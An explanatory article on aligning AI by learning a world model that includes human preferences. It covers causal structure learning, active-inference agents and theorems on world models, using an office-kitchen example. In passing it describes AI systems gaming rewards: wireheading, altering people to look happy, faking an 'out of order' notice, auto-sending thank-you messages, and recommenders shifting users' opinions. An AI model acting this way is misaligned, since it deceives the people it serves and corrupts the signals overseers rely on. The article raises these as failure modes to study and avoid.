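# Learning a model of the world that includes people's preferences, as a way to align AI

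## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to behave in line with what people want and intend. In one family of proposals, an AI system would first learn a model of how the world works. People are part of the world, and what they want explains much of what they do, so a good enough model would have to include their preferences. The system would then choose actions to satisfy the preferences it had learned.

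Researchers have reached this idea from different starting points, including the mathematics of ideal agents and the cognitive science of how people understand one another. Nobody has built a complete system of this kind, but researchers have proposed designs and demonstrated single steps on a small scale.

### Why learn preferences at all

The obvious alternative to having an agent learn values is to code them in directly, which *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes as very hard, with a constant risk that mistakes do serious harm. In its research agenda, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) starts from the same difficulty and concludes that agents will have to learn what to value.

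The computer scientist Bill Hibbard gives the fullest reasons for learning people's values in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He imagines a company whose AI talks with everyone through a personal device, and a chief executive who instructs it to maximise profits. A human manager would balance that order against norms such as not stealing, but the machine follows such norms only if somebody has put them into its instructions. People are bad at listing their own values, and Hibbard cites an experiment in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes handed a man the photograph he had turned down, and many of the men explained why they had picked it. Hibbard compares the problem to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language beat programs that followed linguists' rules, and he expects learning to work better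 for values too. The comparison is limited because nobody can check a learned set of values the way a bilingual reader can check a translation.

A second alternative is to train on approval. In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward, which people can give when they like what they see. But the system can earn reward without doing what people wanted. Hibbard himself proposed in 2001 that AI should learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language and treat it as reward. He later conceded that a capable system might alter people so that they showed more happiness. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) classify the ways such agents go wrong, including badly specified rewards, "wireheading" (the agent takes over its own reward signal) and situations unlike those in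 training. They also describe remedies for each type. Training a system with rewards also does not necessarily make it pursue reward for its own sake.

A system that learns preferences still uses people's approval, but it treats a thumbs-up as evidence of what the person wanted, not as the goal itself. This approach could also achieve more than copying what people do. As *What is ambitious value learning?* points out, an imitator can at best match human performance, whereas a system that had learned what people care about could find better ways to provide it.

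### A kitchen, and the terms that describe it

For example, an AI assistant might watch an office kitchen where one person takes either tea or coffee each morning. On some days the coffee machine has an "out of order" notice. The assistant's job is to be useful to this person, and it can order supplies, call the repair firm and ask questions.

In the first week, the notice is up from Monday to Wednesday, and the person has tea. On Thursday and Friday the notice is gone, and the person has coffee. An assistant that only counted drinks would order more tea, because the person had tea three times and coffee twice, but anyone who had seen the notice would order coffee beans.

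The person and the assistant are both *agents*, which take in observations and choose actions. Each has a *world model*, an internal model of how its surroundings behave, which it uses to predict the results of each action. Much of a world model consists of *latent variables*, things the model includes but the agent does not observe directly. The assistant sees the cup and the notice, but not whether the machine works, whether the person has read the notice, or which drink the person likes.

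A *preference* ranks outcomes, and a *utility function* expresses the ranking in numbers. Suppose coffee is worth 1 to this person, tea 0.6 and no drink 0, and that there is no time to boil a kettle if the machine fails. Trying the machine then has an average value equal to the chance that it works, so the person should try it only if that chance is above 0.6. A utility function can express any ranking that is complete (it compares every pair of outcomes) and transitive, as Hibbard explains. Somebody who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has no best drink, and no utility function can express their preferences.

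*Bayes' rule* sets how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

In words, a hypothesis gains probability to the extent that it made the evidence more likely than its rivals did. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds between "prefers coffee" and "prefers tea", and that either kind of person takes their favourite with probability 0.9 when the machine works. With the notice up, both kinds are equally likely to take tea, so the three cups of tea do not change the odds. Each coffee on a working day multiplies the odds in favour of coffee by 0.9/0.1 = 9. By Friday evening the odds are 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.99, even though the person drank more tea than coffee. The probabilities are invented, but the lesson does not depend on them. The assistant got the preference right because it had a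 correct idea of what the notice does.

The person's beliefs matter as well as their tastes. The same coffee drinker may leave the machine alone one day when the notice is up and try it the next, because a colleague has mentioned that the repairer came. To make sense of this, the assistant needs *theory of mind*, the capacity to represent another agent's beliefs, wishes and intentions. The psychologists Premack and Woodruff introduced the term in 1978. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) argues that world models work well for an agent on its own, but that without theory of mind, simple prediction treats the changes other agents cause as noise. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) argues similarly for a "mental world model" of users' beliefs, goals and values, alongside the physical one.

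*Inverse planning* means working back from an agent's actions to the goals and beliefs that would explain them. Its machine-learning form is *inverse reinforcement learning*, and the calculation about the week's drinks was a very small example of it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) notes that such methods assume people act effectively to get what they want. In the kitchen example, the figure 0.9 represented that assumption. An assistant watching somebody who presses the wrong button half the time would need a different figure.

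The last term is *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both serve to make observations probable under the agent's own world model. Perception revises the agent's beliefs, and action changes the world. The agent's preferences are part of its world model, which assigns high probability to the outcomes the agent prefers.

### From value learners to a roadmap

An early formal version of the proposal came from Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. His worry was that an extremely intelligent agent built to maximise reward would often work at cross-purposes to people. He defined a "value learner" instead, an agent that begins without knowing its utility function and gathers evidence about it. The agent picks the action a that gives the highest value to

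$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here h is a possible history of the agent's observations and actions over its whole life, and U is a candidate utility function. To evaluate an action, the agent considers the histories that might follow from it. It scores each history under every candidate, weights the scores by how probable each candidate would be *given that history*, and adds up the results. The most important feature, as the forum discussion *value learners and wireheading* points out, is that the weights are the ones that would hold if that future came to pass.

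Dewey's design can learn any utility function, provided that the designers specify what counts as evidence about it. Most of the difficulty lies in specifying this. Suppose the designers of the kitchen assistant use a crude rule that treats every cup of tea as evidence that the person wants tea, and suppose tea is easier to supply than coffee. The assistant can then score well by hanging the notice on a working coffee machine. The person drinks tea, the rule counts this as evidence that they want it, and the assistant serves them tea for the rest of the year. A rule that allowed for the notice would remove this opportunity, since tea drunk while the notice was up would not count as evidence. Armstrong calls the general danger "motivated value selection". He works out when it arises for some types of agent and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

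Hibbard thought the problem was circular, because learning human values takes powerful AI, and powerful AI is safe only once it has those values. He therefore proposed separating learning from acting. In his design, a first agent only builds a model of the world, learning from a record of many people, each talking to their own limited assistant. A second agent then acts in the world. It gets its values by describing possible futures to the modelled people and asking them to rate each one between 0 and 1. The designers never have to decipher the model, because they can ask it questions in ordinary language, but they do have to trust that a modelled person answers as the real one would. Hibbard also offers a proof that the first agent will report its model honestly, which relies on that agent not predicting the effects of its report.

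The fullest recent statement of the proposal is *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, which Lancelot Da Costa, Karl Friston and colleagues published in 2024 and revised in August 2025. Its thesis is that building agents that learn a good model of the world, including a good model of human preferences, is a possible path to aligned AI. Earlier work on machine theory of mind mostly fixed the structure of the other person's world model in advance and learned only its parameters. Da Costa and colleagues want the machine to learn the structure too, because a person may divide up the world differently from the machine. They work within active inference, which treats preferences as part of an agent's world model, so learning that model includes learning the preferences. Readers who do not already accept the theory will want an argument for treating preferences this way, since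 people expect many things they do not want.

The paper calls itself a roadmap and its treatment of alignment conceptual. It uses Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics as an illustration, without claiming that the laws would solve anything. Building the system would first require agents that can represent other agents whose models differ from their own, which the paper describes as "a capability that remains to be developed".

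Some parts exist in simpler forms. Researchers in computational psychiatry routinely compare models of a patient's choices and keep the one that explains them best, and Da Costa and colleagues propose giving machines the same skill. In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, an agent learns the structure of a small game from scratch, starting with random movements of a paddle. An office is far more complex than a small game, and a society more complex still. *A neuro-inspired computational framework for AGI*, a review of the field, lists stable, general-purpose methods for realistic settings as an unsolved problem.

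### The steps and what each one assumes

The proposal has eight steps, which depend on one another, so an error in one can carry into later ones. For example, an assistant that never learned what the notice means will misjudge the person's taste however well it reasons about tastes. The fifth step needs separate attention because an assistant can understand what people want without acting for their benefit. A salesman may know exactly what a customer wants and use that knowledge for himself. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, studied a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal and found that learning to predict a partner did not produce cooperation in agents that gave the partner's outcomes no weight.

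| Step | In the kitchen | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a causal model | Work out that taking down the notice would not mend the machine | The assistant's observations and experiments hold enough information to tell causes from coincidences. |
| Find people in it | Tell the part of the model that stands for the person from the part that stands for the kettle | The learned model represents people as distinct things with beliefs and wishes, in a form that somebody can locate. |
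| Infer their preferences | Conclude that the person likes coffee, despite the three cups of tea | People's choices follow from their wants and beliefs in a regular way, mistakes included. |
| Match their concepts to the machine's | Find what "a decent coffee" corresponds to in a model that may sort drinks by temperature and caffeine | The machine's categories come close enough to human ones for a translation to exist. |
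| Make those preferences the goal | Call the repair firm because the person wants coffee | Designers can make the preferences themselves, and no convenient stand-in for them, govern what the system does. |
| Handle doubt | Ask before ordering ten kilos of beans on the strength of one week | The system is unsure in the places where it is likely to be wrong. |
| Handle change and disagreement | Respond when the person gives up caffeine, or when a colleague objects to the smell | There is a defensible rule for whose preferences count, and as of when. |
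| Test the result | Check that the assistant also behaves well in a kitchen it has never seen | Behaviour under test predicts behaviour elsewhere, even if the system can tell the two apart. |

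## Learning a causal model of the world

An assistant that has watched the kitchen for a month can probably predict each morning's drink from the notice, because it only needs to know which things tend to occur together. But it may still have no idea what would happen if it took the notice down. It needs a *causal model* to choose an action, because it has to know what the action would change.

### Why prediction is not enough

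Suppose 70% of an assistant's users are satisfied. A message of thanks comes from 80% of the satisfied users and, out of politeness, from 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 users, 560 satisfied people and 30 dissatisfied ones send thanks. A user who sends thanks therefore has a 560/590, or about 95%, chance of being satisfied.

Now suppose the assistant can cause thanks to appear, for instance with a ready-written thank-you that goes out whenever somebody closes the window. All 1,000 users now send thanks, and 700 of them are satisfied, exactly as before. Seeing thanks raises the probability of satisfaction to 95%, but causing thanks leaves it at 70%. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use the standard notation for this difference:

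$$P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{thanks}) \approx 0.95 \qquad P(\text{satisfied} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{thanks})) = 0.70$$

The "do" marks an *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside and overrides its usual causes. A record of who was satisfied and who sent thanks, however long, gives the assistant only the 95%. To work out the 70%, it needs a *causal Bayesian network*, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and no loops, plus the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The assistant multiplies these probabilities to make ordinary predictions. For an intervention, it does the same but leaves out the factor for the variable it is forcing. Here the only arrow runs from satisfaction to thanks, so the factors are P(satisfied) and P(thanks | satisfied). Forcing the thanks removes the second factor and leaves P(satisfied), which is 0.7.

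An assistant that used the 95% figure to choose its actions would predict a large benefit from producing thank-you messages. This is one way a system could come to tamper with signs of approval.

### Scoring a network against the data

In the thanks example the arrow came with the story. An agent in the world has to find out which arrows there are, and often which variables there are, and this is *structure learning*. Da Costa and colleagues write the unknown process that generates the agent's data as

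$$\eta = (s, \theta, m)$$

Here m is the causal network, θ is the set of parameters that give the strength of each link, and s is the current state of the variables. In the kitchen, m might include an arrow from the notice to the drink, θ would include the probability of tea when the notice is up, and s would include whether the machine works this morning. The agent is uncertain about all three and has to infer them together.

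To compare networks, the agent uses *model evidence*, the probability that a network gives to the observed data, averaged over everything the network leaves open. Its logarithm splits into two parts:

$$\log P(d) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P(\eta \mid d)}[\log P(d \mid \eta)]}_{\text{accuracy}} - \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P(\eta \mid d)\,\|\,P(\eta)]}_{\text{complexity}}$$

Accuracy is how well the agent's updated beliefs account for the data d. Complexity is how far those beliefs moved from where they started, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL. A network with many parameters can fit almost any data, but usually only by changing many beliefs.

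Ten days in the kitchen are enough to try this out. The notice was up on five days, and the person had tea on all five. It was absent on the other five, and the person had tea on one of them. Without a link between notice and drink, the person has tea with the same probability p every day. With a link, the probability is p when the notice is up and q when it is not. If the assistant starts with uniform priors, treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the evidence for each network is

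$$\text{no link:}\quad \int_0^1 p^6(1-p)^4\,dp = \frac{6!\,4!}{11!} = \frac{1}{2310}$$

$$\text{link:}\quad \int_0^1 p^5\,dp \int_0^1 q(1-q)^4\,dq = \frac{1}{6}\times\frac{1}{30} = \frac{1}{180}$$

The data are about 13 times (2310/180) as probable with a link as without one. An assistant that began with even odds would now give the link a probability of about 93%. In natural logarithms, the network without a link has accuracy −7.17 and complexity 0.58, and the network with a link has accuracy −3.75 and complexity 1.44. The extra parameter therefore raises complexity by 0.86 and accuracy by 3.42.

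This was easy because there were only two candidates. Even with no hidden variables, three variables allow 25 networks, and ten allow more than 4 × 10¹⁸. Da Costa and colleagues identify this rapid growth as a main obstacle to structure learning at scale. Computing the exact evidence is usually infeasible too, so in practice an agent computes a bound on it, the *variational free energy*. Some methods keep a few candidate networks and repeatedly revise them. Others train a neural network to assemble candidates piece by piece, producing the more probable ones more often. Da Costa and colleagues warn against committing to a single best network, because several may fit equally well. They also suggest updating beliefs about the current state after every observation, link strengths after a small batch, and the network itself after a larger one.

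An agent can also simplify a network it has already fitted, using *Bayesian model reduction*. It starts with a permissive prior, written P_λ, and works out its updated beliefs once. It can then score a more restrictive prior, P_λ′, without fitting anything again:

$$\frac{P_{\lambda'}(d)}{P_{\lambda}(d)} = \mathbb{E}_{P_{\lambda}(\eta \mid d)}\left[\frac{P_{\lambda'}(\eta)}{P_{\lambda}(\eta)}\right]$$

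In words, the agent averages the ratio of the new prior to the old one over what it now believes. A ratio above 1 means that the simpler version has more evidence. In the kitchen, the simplification to test is that the notice makes no difference, which forces p and q to be equal. After ten days, the assistant's beliefs about them have densities 6p⁵ and 30q(1−q)⁴. Averaging along the line where p equals q gives

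$$180\int_0^1 x^6(1-x)^4\,dx = \frac{180}{2310} \approx 0.08$$

This is the reciprocal of the earlier factor of 13, so the assistant keeps the link. If the person had taken tea on one day in five with or without the notice, the ratio would have been 900/495, or about 1.8, and the assistant would have dropped the link. Da Costa and colleagues advise using the method only once there is a reasonable amount of data, because otherwise the agent fits its prior to noise.

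Model reduction starts with an overly large model and prunes it. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* describes the opposite approach, in which the agent starts with nothing and adds a part to its model only when the causes already there cannot explain a new observation. This tends to produce a model specialized for one situation, whereas the same large model can be pruned to suit many.

Either way, the agent still has to search, and Da Costa and colleagues would narrow the search by building in *core knowledge*, meaning facts that hold in any world the agent might be in. They draw on research suggesting that infants are born with systems for representing objects, places, agents, numbers, geometry, social groups and other people's mental states. One such fact is that agents can interact at a distance but objects cannot. They conclude that if two things seem to interact across a gap, at least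 one of them is certainly an agent. This is too strong, because magnets attract each other across a gap and a wireless switch can turn on a kettle. But the rule could still save a lot of learning if it is treated as a default that evidence can overturn. When a person reads the notice from the doorway and turns towards the kettle, the assistant can infer that either the person or the sheet of paper is probably an agent, and then work out which.

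### Which way the arrow points

The ten-day calculation shows that notice and drink go together. It does not show that the notice causes the tea. The four possible combinations (tea or coffee, with or without the notice) occurred 5, 0, 1 and 4 times. If the assistant starts with a uniform prior over how often each combination occurs, an arrow from notice to drink gives the ten days a probability of 1/360,360. An arrow from drink to notice gives exactly the same number. The tie would survive any amount of further watching, because

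$$P(\text{notice})\,P(\text{drink} \mid \text{notice}) = P(\text{drink})\,P(\text{notice} \mid \text{drink})$$

so either arrow can reproduce whatever pattern the other can. As Richens and Everitt point out, nobody can recover the direction from the joint distribution alone without further assumptions. A third network fits too, in which a fault in the machine causes both the notice and the tea. A person would rule out the arrow from drink to notice by remembering that the notice went up first, but timing does not rule out the fault.

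The assistant needs to know why the person isn't having coffee, because the right action depends on the cause. If the notice alone is stopping them, the assistant should take it down. If the machine is faulty, the assistant should call the repair firm, because taking down the notice would only leave the person pressing buttons on a broken machine.

An intervention can separate these explanations. On five mornings when the notice is up, the assistant takes it down before the person arrives. If the notice alone was affecting the person's choice, drinks should now follow the pattern of days without one. If the machine is broken, the person should still have tea. Suppose they have tea on all five mornings, and the notice has always gone up exactly when the machine failed. Given what the assistant learned from the first ten days, this result has a probability of 6/11 under the fault network and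 1/77 under the notice network, so the experiment favours the fault by a factor of 42.

The notice itself may also affect what people drink. Someone who sees it on a working machine will probably believe it and have tea, but to test that, the assistant would have to put up a false notice. Both experiments involve misleading people, so a considerate assistant would prefer to ask them, or to wait until someone forgets to take the notice down after a repair. Such an accident can replace the experiment only if it is unrelated to what people wanted to drink that day.

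### What researchers have built

In *AXIOM*, Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025) built an active inference agent that learns arcade-style games from raw pixels. The agent sorts the pixels of each frame into objects and groups the objects into types by colour and shape. It learns a set of simple motions, such as falling and bouncing, and which circumstances switch an object from one motion to another or bring a reward. When no existing component of its model explains a new observation well enough, it adds one. Every 500 frames, it looks for components of its interaction model that it can merge, which is a form of model reduction. By merging components from several occasions when a ball reached the bottom of the screen and the agent lost points, it can learn that it will lose points wherever a ball reaches the bottom edge. It chooses actions both for the reward it expects and for what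 they would teach it about how objects interact.

Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two strong neural-network systems on ten games, with 10,000 steps of play in each. BBF learns which actions lead to reward without building a separate world model, and DreamerV3 trains a world model and plans with it. The table gives the total reward at the end of the 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without model reduction |
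|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 |

Heins and colleagues write that AXIOM matched or beat BBF and DreamerV3 in every game, but by their own figures it trailed both rivals in Cross and Drive. It had the highest average in six games and tied with the better rival in two. Its lead is very large in Gold and Hunt, but in Bounce and Impact scores vary so much between runs that its lead over DreamerV3 is doubtful. Model reduction accounted for about three-quarters of the score in Gold and Hunt but lowered the score in Cross, where merging components early discouraged exploration. AXIOM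 used between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Both rivals improve with more play in the games where they had learned almost nothing, so the results measure how quickly AXIOM learns and don't show that it would end up the better player.

The games suit AXIOM because its designers also made the benchmark. They used single-coloured shapes that move along continuous paths and seldom interact, and built matching assumptions into the agent. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) describes those assumptions as suited to the kind of motion found in arcade games. Heins and colleagues list the hand-built assumptions as their main limitation and hope that later versions will learn them from data. The team also tested AXIOM by changing the objects' appearance halfway through a game. Changing their shape did little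 harm to its performance, but when their colour changed, AXIOM treated them as new types of object and had to relearn how they moved.

Theory-based reinforcement learning, an earlier line of work, had a similar advantage. Da Costa and colleagues describe an agent that held beliefs about which program might be running a simplified Atari game and learned about as efficiently as people do. The agent searched among programs generated from the same code as the games. An AI assistant in an office would not have this advantage, because nobody can give it equivalent code for an office.

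Work from 2026 has not closed this gap. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) argues on engineering grounds for using active inference in robots, and describes learning as covering parameters "and, in principle, structure". *JAXbounce* (October 2026) offers a Pong-like game as a benchmark for extending active inference beyond low-dimensional environments. Another approach is to train a large model to predict what happens next, without explicit networks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) does this for the text-based environments in which language-model agents work. This approach covers far more of the world than an arcade game does, but it does not give designers a readable diagram of causes.

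No system like AXIOM appears to have learned a model of another agent as something with its own beliefs and wishes. AXIOM can represent an object's position, colour, shape, type and motion. If an opponent chased the player, AXIOM could learn that this type of object moves towards the player when it is near, but it has no variable for what the opponent wants or where the opponent thinks the player is. Albarracin and colleagues' agents learned to predict a partner's moves, but did not discover from raw data that the partner has a world model different from their own.

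### Proofs that capable agents must have world models

Developers may not need to build in structure learning. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved that an agent that performs well across enough different situations must have learned a model of its surroundings, whatever its design and training. The *good regulator theorem* of 1970, which people used to cite for a similar claim, shows only that some best controller responds to each state of a system in a fixed way, as Richens and Everitt explain. Even a controller that always does the same thing can meet that condition.

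Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision in an environment of causally linked variables. Somebody intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing a variable or adding noise to it, and tells the agent what they have done. The agent must then decide well without retraining. If it decides optimally under all such interventions on any of the variables, an outsider can use its decisions alone to reconstruct the causal network of variables that affect its utility. The reconstruction includes the network's arrows and probabilities, even for variables that the agent never observes. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links.

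The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the kitchen assistant sets out either a coffee cup or a tea bag each morning without seeing the kitchen, and scores a point for guessing right. Somebody tells it that they will disable the machine with probability r and otherwise make sure it works. If the person always has tea when the machine is broken, and has tea on one day in five when it works, the probability of tea is 0.2 + 0.8r. The assistant should therefore switch to tea once r passes 3/8. An observer who finds this switching point has one equation relating the two probabilities of tea, and other interventions give more equations. If interfering with the notice alone never changes the assistant's choice, the observer can conclude that the assistant treats the notice as irrelevant to the drink.

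The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its score, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without this assumption. It also requires the best decision to depend on how the environment behaves, and it excludes some finely tuned environments in which a variable has no effect on the average score. The most demanding condition is that the agent must cope with interventions on every variable, which no real system is likely to do in full. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer interventions would have learned a less complete network. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal network is enough for an agent to make good decisions after an intervention.

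Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, look at an agent that stays in one environment and pursues many goals. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can see in full. Its rules do not change, and every state is reachable from every other. The goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between such sequences. The agent must succeed at each goal with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best achievable probability. The theorem is that its choices then determine the probability P of moving from any state to any other after a given action, with an error of at most

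$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a true probability of 0.8 and an agent that does 90% as well as possible, the error is at most 0.19 when n is 11 and 0.06 when n is 101. The method is again to offer the agent either-or goals and see which option it pursues. Richens and colleagues prove an exception for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, which can act optimally without their behaviour revealing anything about these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

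An agent can satisfy the 2025 theorem and know less about causes than the 2024 theorem requires. If two things change in the same time step, an agent can achieve all its goals without knowing which causes the other. For example, an assistant in a kitchen that never changes could do everything asked of it without knowing whether the fault causes the notice or the reverse. It would make mistakes when somebody changed the arrangement, for instance by putting the notice up a day before planned maintenance. The error bound is also large relative to the probability of a rare event, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about something that happens one day in a thousand.

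Neither theorem implies that a capable agent has an explicit model of anyone's preferences. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only variables that affect the agent's own score. If the assistant is scored on keeping the cupboard stocked, the person's taste matters only as far as it affects the stock, and how much they dislike bad tea may not matter at all. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, but an agent can't see a person's preferences. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would need to learn about hidden variables. Papers from 2026 on related questions include *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* and *What Capable Agents Must Know*, which concerns decisions under uncertainty.

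Even a perfect model of how the kitchen changes would give the assistant only the probability that the person takes tea in each situation. That probability could be the same whether the person prefers tea or wrongly believes the coffee machine is broken. The theorems also show only that someone could compute a world model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't show that the agent uses such a model to plan. The theorems also don't show that any particular part of the agent represents a person, so designers who want the agent to act on somebody's preferences still have to find how that person is represented in what it has learned.

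## Finding people inside the learned model

After a month in the kitchen, the assistant's world model might cover the notice, the fault, the kettle and the drink that ends up in the cup, but nothing in it is labeled "person". If the model is a neural network, it has no named variables either, only a large set of numbers used together to predict what happens next. Responding to the surroundings doesn't distinguish a person from the coffee machine, which heats water when it is cold and pours when somebody presses a button.

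### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would behave differently if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

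To make this testable, Kenton and colleagues pair every variable in a causal model with a *mechanism*, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the person's choice between machine and kettle is their *policy*, the rule they choose by. The mechanism for the drink in the cup includes the chance that the machine works. Swapping the cup on a single morning changes a variable and leaves the person no time to adapt, whereas making the machine less reliable every morning, and letting the person find out, changes a mechanism.

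The experimenter varies one item while holding everything else fixed, and draws an arrow from it to whatever responds. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V then needs two more checks. First, the experimenter cuts W off from everything it affects. If V's mechanism still responds to changes in W's mechanism, W matters for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Second, the experimenter cuts V off from everything it affects. If V's mechanism now stops responding, V had been adapting because of its effects. When an arrow passes both checks, V is a decision and W is something the decision serves.

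The person in the kitchen passes the test, which labels their choice a decision and their enjoyment its goal. If the machine's chance of working falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and they know it, they will use the kettle instead, since the machine is worth trying only above 0.6. If all drinks tasted the same to them, they would stop caring how reliable the machine was, so its reliability matters to them only as a means. If the coffee became disgusting, they would switch to tea, and the model contains no further effect of their enjoyment that could explain the switch. If a colleague handed them a random drink whatever they chose, they would have no reason to adapt to these changes.

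A thermostat fails this test of agency because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if an electrician had altered the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the altered heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most reinforcement learning the same way, counting the training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces. The coffee machine also fails, because it would keep pouring if the spout emptied into the drain. An assistant that treated the machine and its manufacturer as one system would find an agent, but that agent's goal would be to sell coffee machines.

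Running such experiments on a real person would be slow and often dishonest. An assistant could run them inside its world model instead, and Kenton and colleagues note that experiments take little effort in software. The assistant's conclusions would then be only as reliable as the model's predictions of what the person would do in situations they have never faced.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the correct result under strict conditions, including that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can impose any relationship between the variables. Under weaker conditions, it still finds the decisions but may also report some that don't exist. It also takes the list of variables as given. If the model has no variable for the person's enjoyment, the procedure gives the label to whatever directly causes that enjoyment, here the drink in the cup. The assistant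 might then keep filling cups for someone who has had enough.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that whether a system counts as an agent depends on how the modeller draws the diagram. A mouse looking for cheese counts as an agent if the diagram shows its mechanisms as separate variables, but not if the diagram omits them, even though both diagrams describe essentially the same causal model. The paper argues for a continuous measure of how goal-directed a system is, based on predicting its behaviour.

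Kenton and colleagues' procedure fails in a case that matters especially for alignment. In an *assistance game*, a machine must serve a goal that a person knows and the machine does not. Because the procedure groups decisions by the goal they serve, it identifies the person and the machine as one agent. Kenton and colleagues leave fixing this to future work. The procedure is less able to separate an assistant from its user the more closely their goals match, and an assistant that confused the two could mistake its own coffee orders for evidence of the user's taste.

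The test can also show whether an AI system has a reason to change the people it models. Earlier work had proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks a model of the user predicts, instead of real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by shifting the user's opinions. But developers usually fit such a model to past clicks, so if people began to react differently to recommendations, the predictions would change and the recommender would learn to recommend different things. By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, the recommender is then influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

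### Searching a world model for goals

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (Gillen et al., 2022) proposes an AI design based on finding a person in the AI's learned world model. It assumes the AI plans by explicit search through this model, which is trained only to predict observations. During training, a program called the "Agentometer" looks for agents in the model, and a recogniser picks out the *operator*, the one person the AI is to serve. Together they produce a probability distribution over the policies the operator might be following. The distribution can draw on everything in the model, including what it has learned about psychology and neuroscience, so it covers what the operator would do in hypothetical situations as well as what they have done.

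A "Utiliscope" turns the distribution over policies into a distribution over utility functions. Each utility function assigns a number to a sequence of the world model's hidden states. Once the estimate is good enough, the designers attach an action selector, which searches for the actions whose predicted results score highest.

The Utiliscope needs a way to judge whether a policy π is pursuing a given utility function U. Gillen and colleagues take a measure of intelligence from Kosoy's work:

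$$g(\pi \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{e \sim \zeta}\,U(\pi', e) \ge \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \zeta}\,U(\pi, e)\Big]$$

Here π′ is a policy drawn at random from a distribution ξ, and e is a possible world drawn from a distribution ζ. The measure is high when a random policy would rarely do as well as π. They combine it with a preference for simple goals:

$$P(U) \propto 2^{\,g(\pi \mid U)} \times 2^{-K(U)}$$

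K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. A utility function is therefore probable if it has a short description and the person is unusually good at satisfying it.

Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of morning in the kitchen, and the machine works on six of them. The person has coffee on five of those six and makes tea on the sixth because they misread the display. They also make tea on the four kinds of morning when the machine is broken. A policy picks coffee or tea for each kind of morning, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, all equally likely under ξ. Under each candidate goal, a policy scores one point for every kind of morning on which the person gets the available drink that the goal ranks highest. The lengths in the table are invented.

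| What the person might want | Policies that do at least as well | Length | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee if the machine works, otherwise tea | 11 | 5 bits | 72.6% |
| Always tea | 638 | 4 bits | 2.5% |
| Coffee if the machine works, except on the one kind of morning when they had tea | 1 | 10 bits | 24.9% |

The last row counts the person's mistake as something they wanted. Gillen and colleagues expect their formula to avoid this error, because a goal full of exceptions takes longer to describe than the plain goal plus a little incompetence. The formula does avoid it here, since specifying which of ten kinds of morning is the exception alone takes more than three bits.

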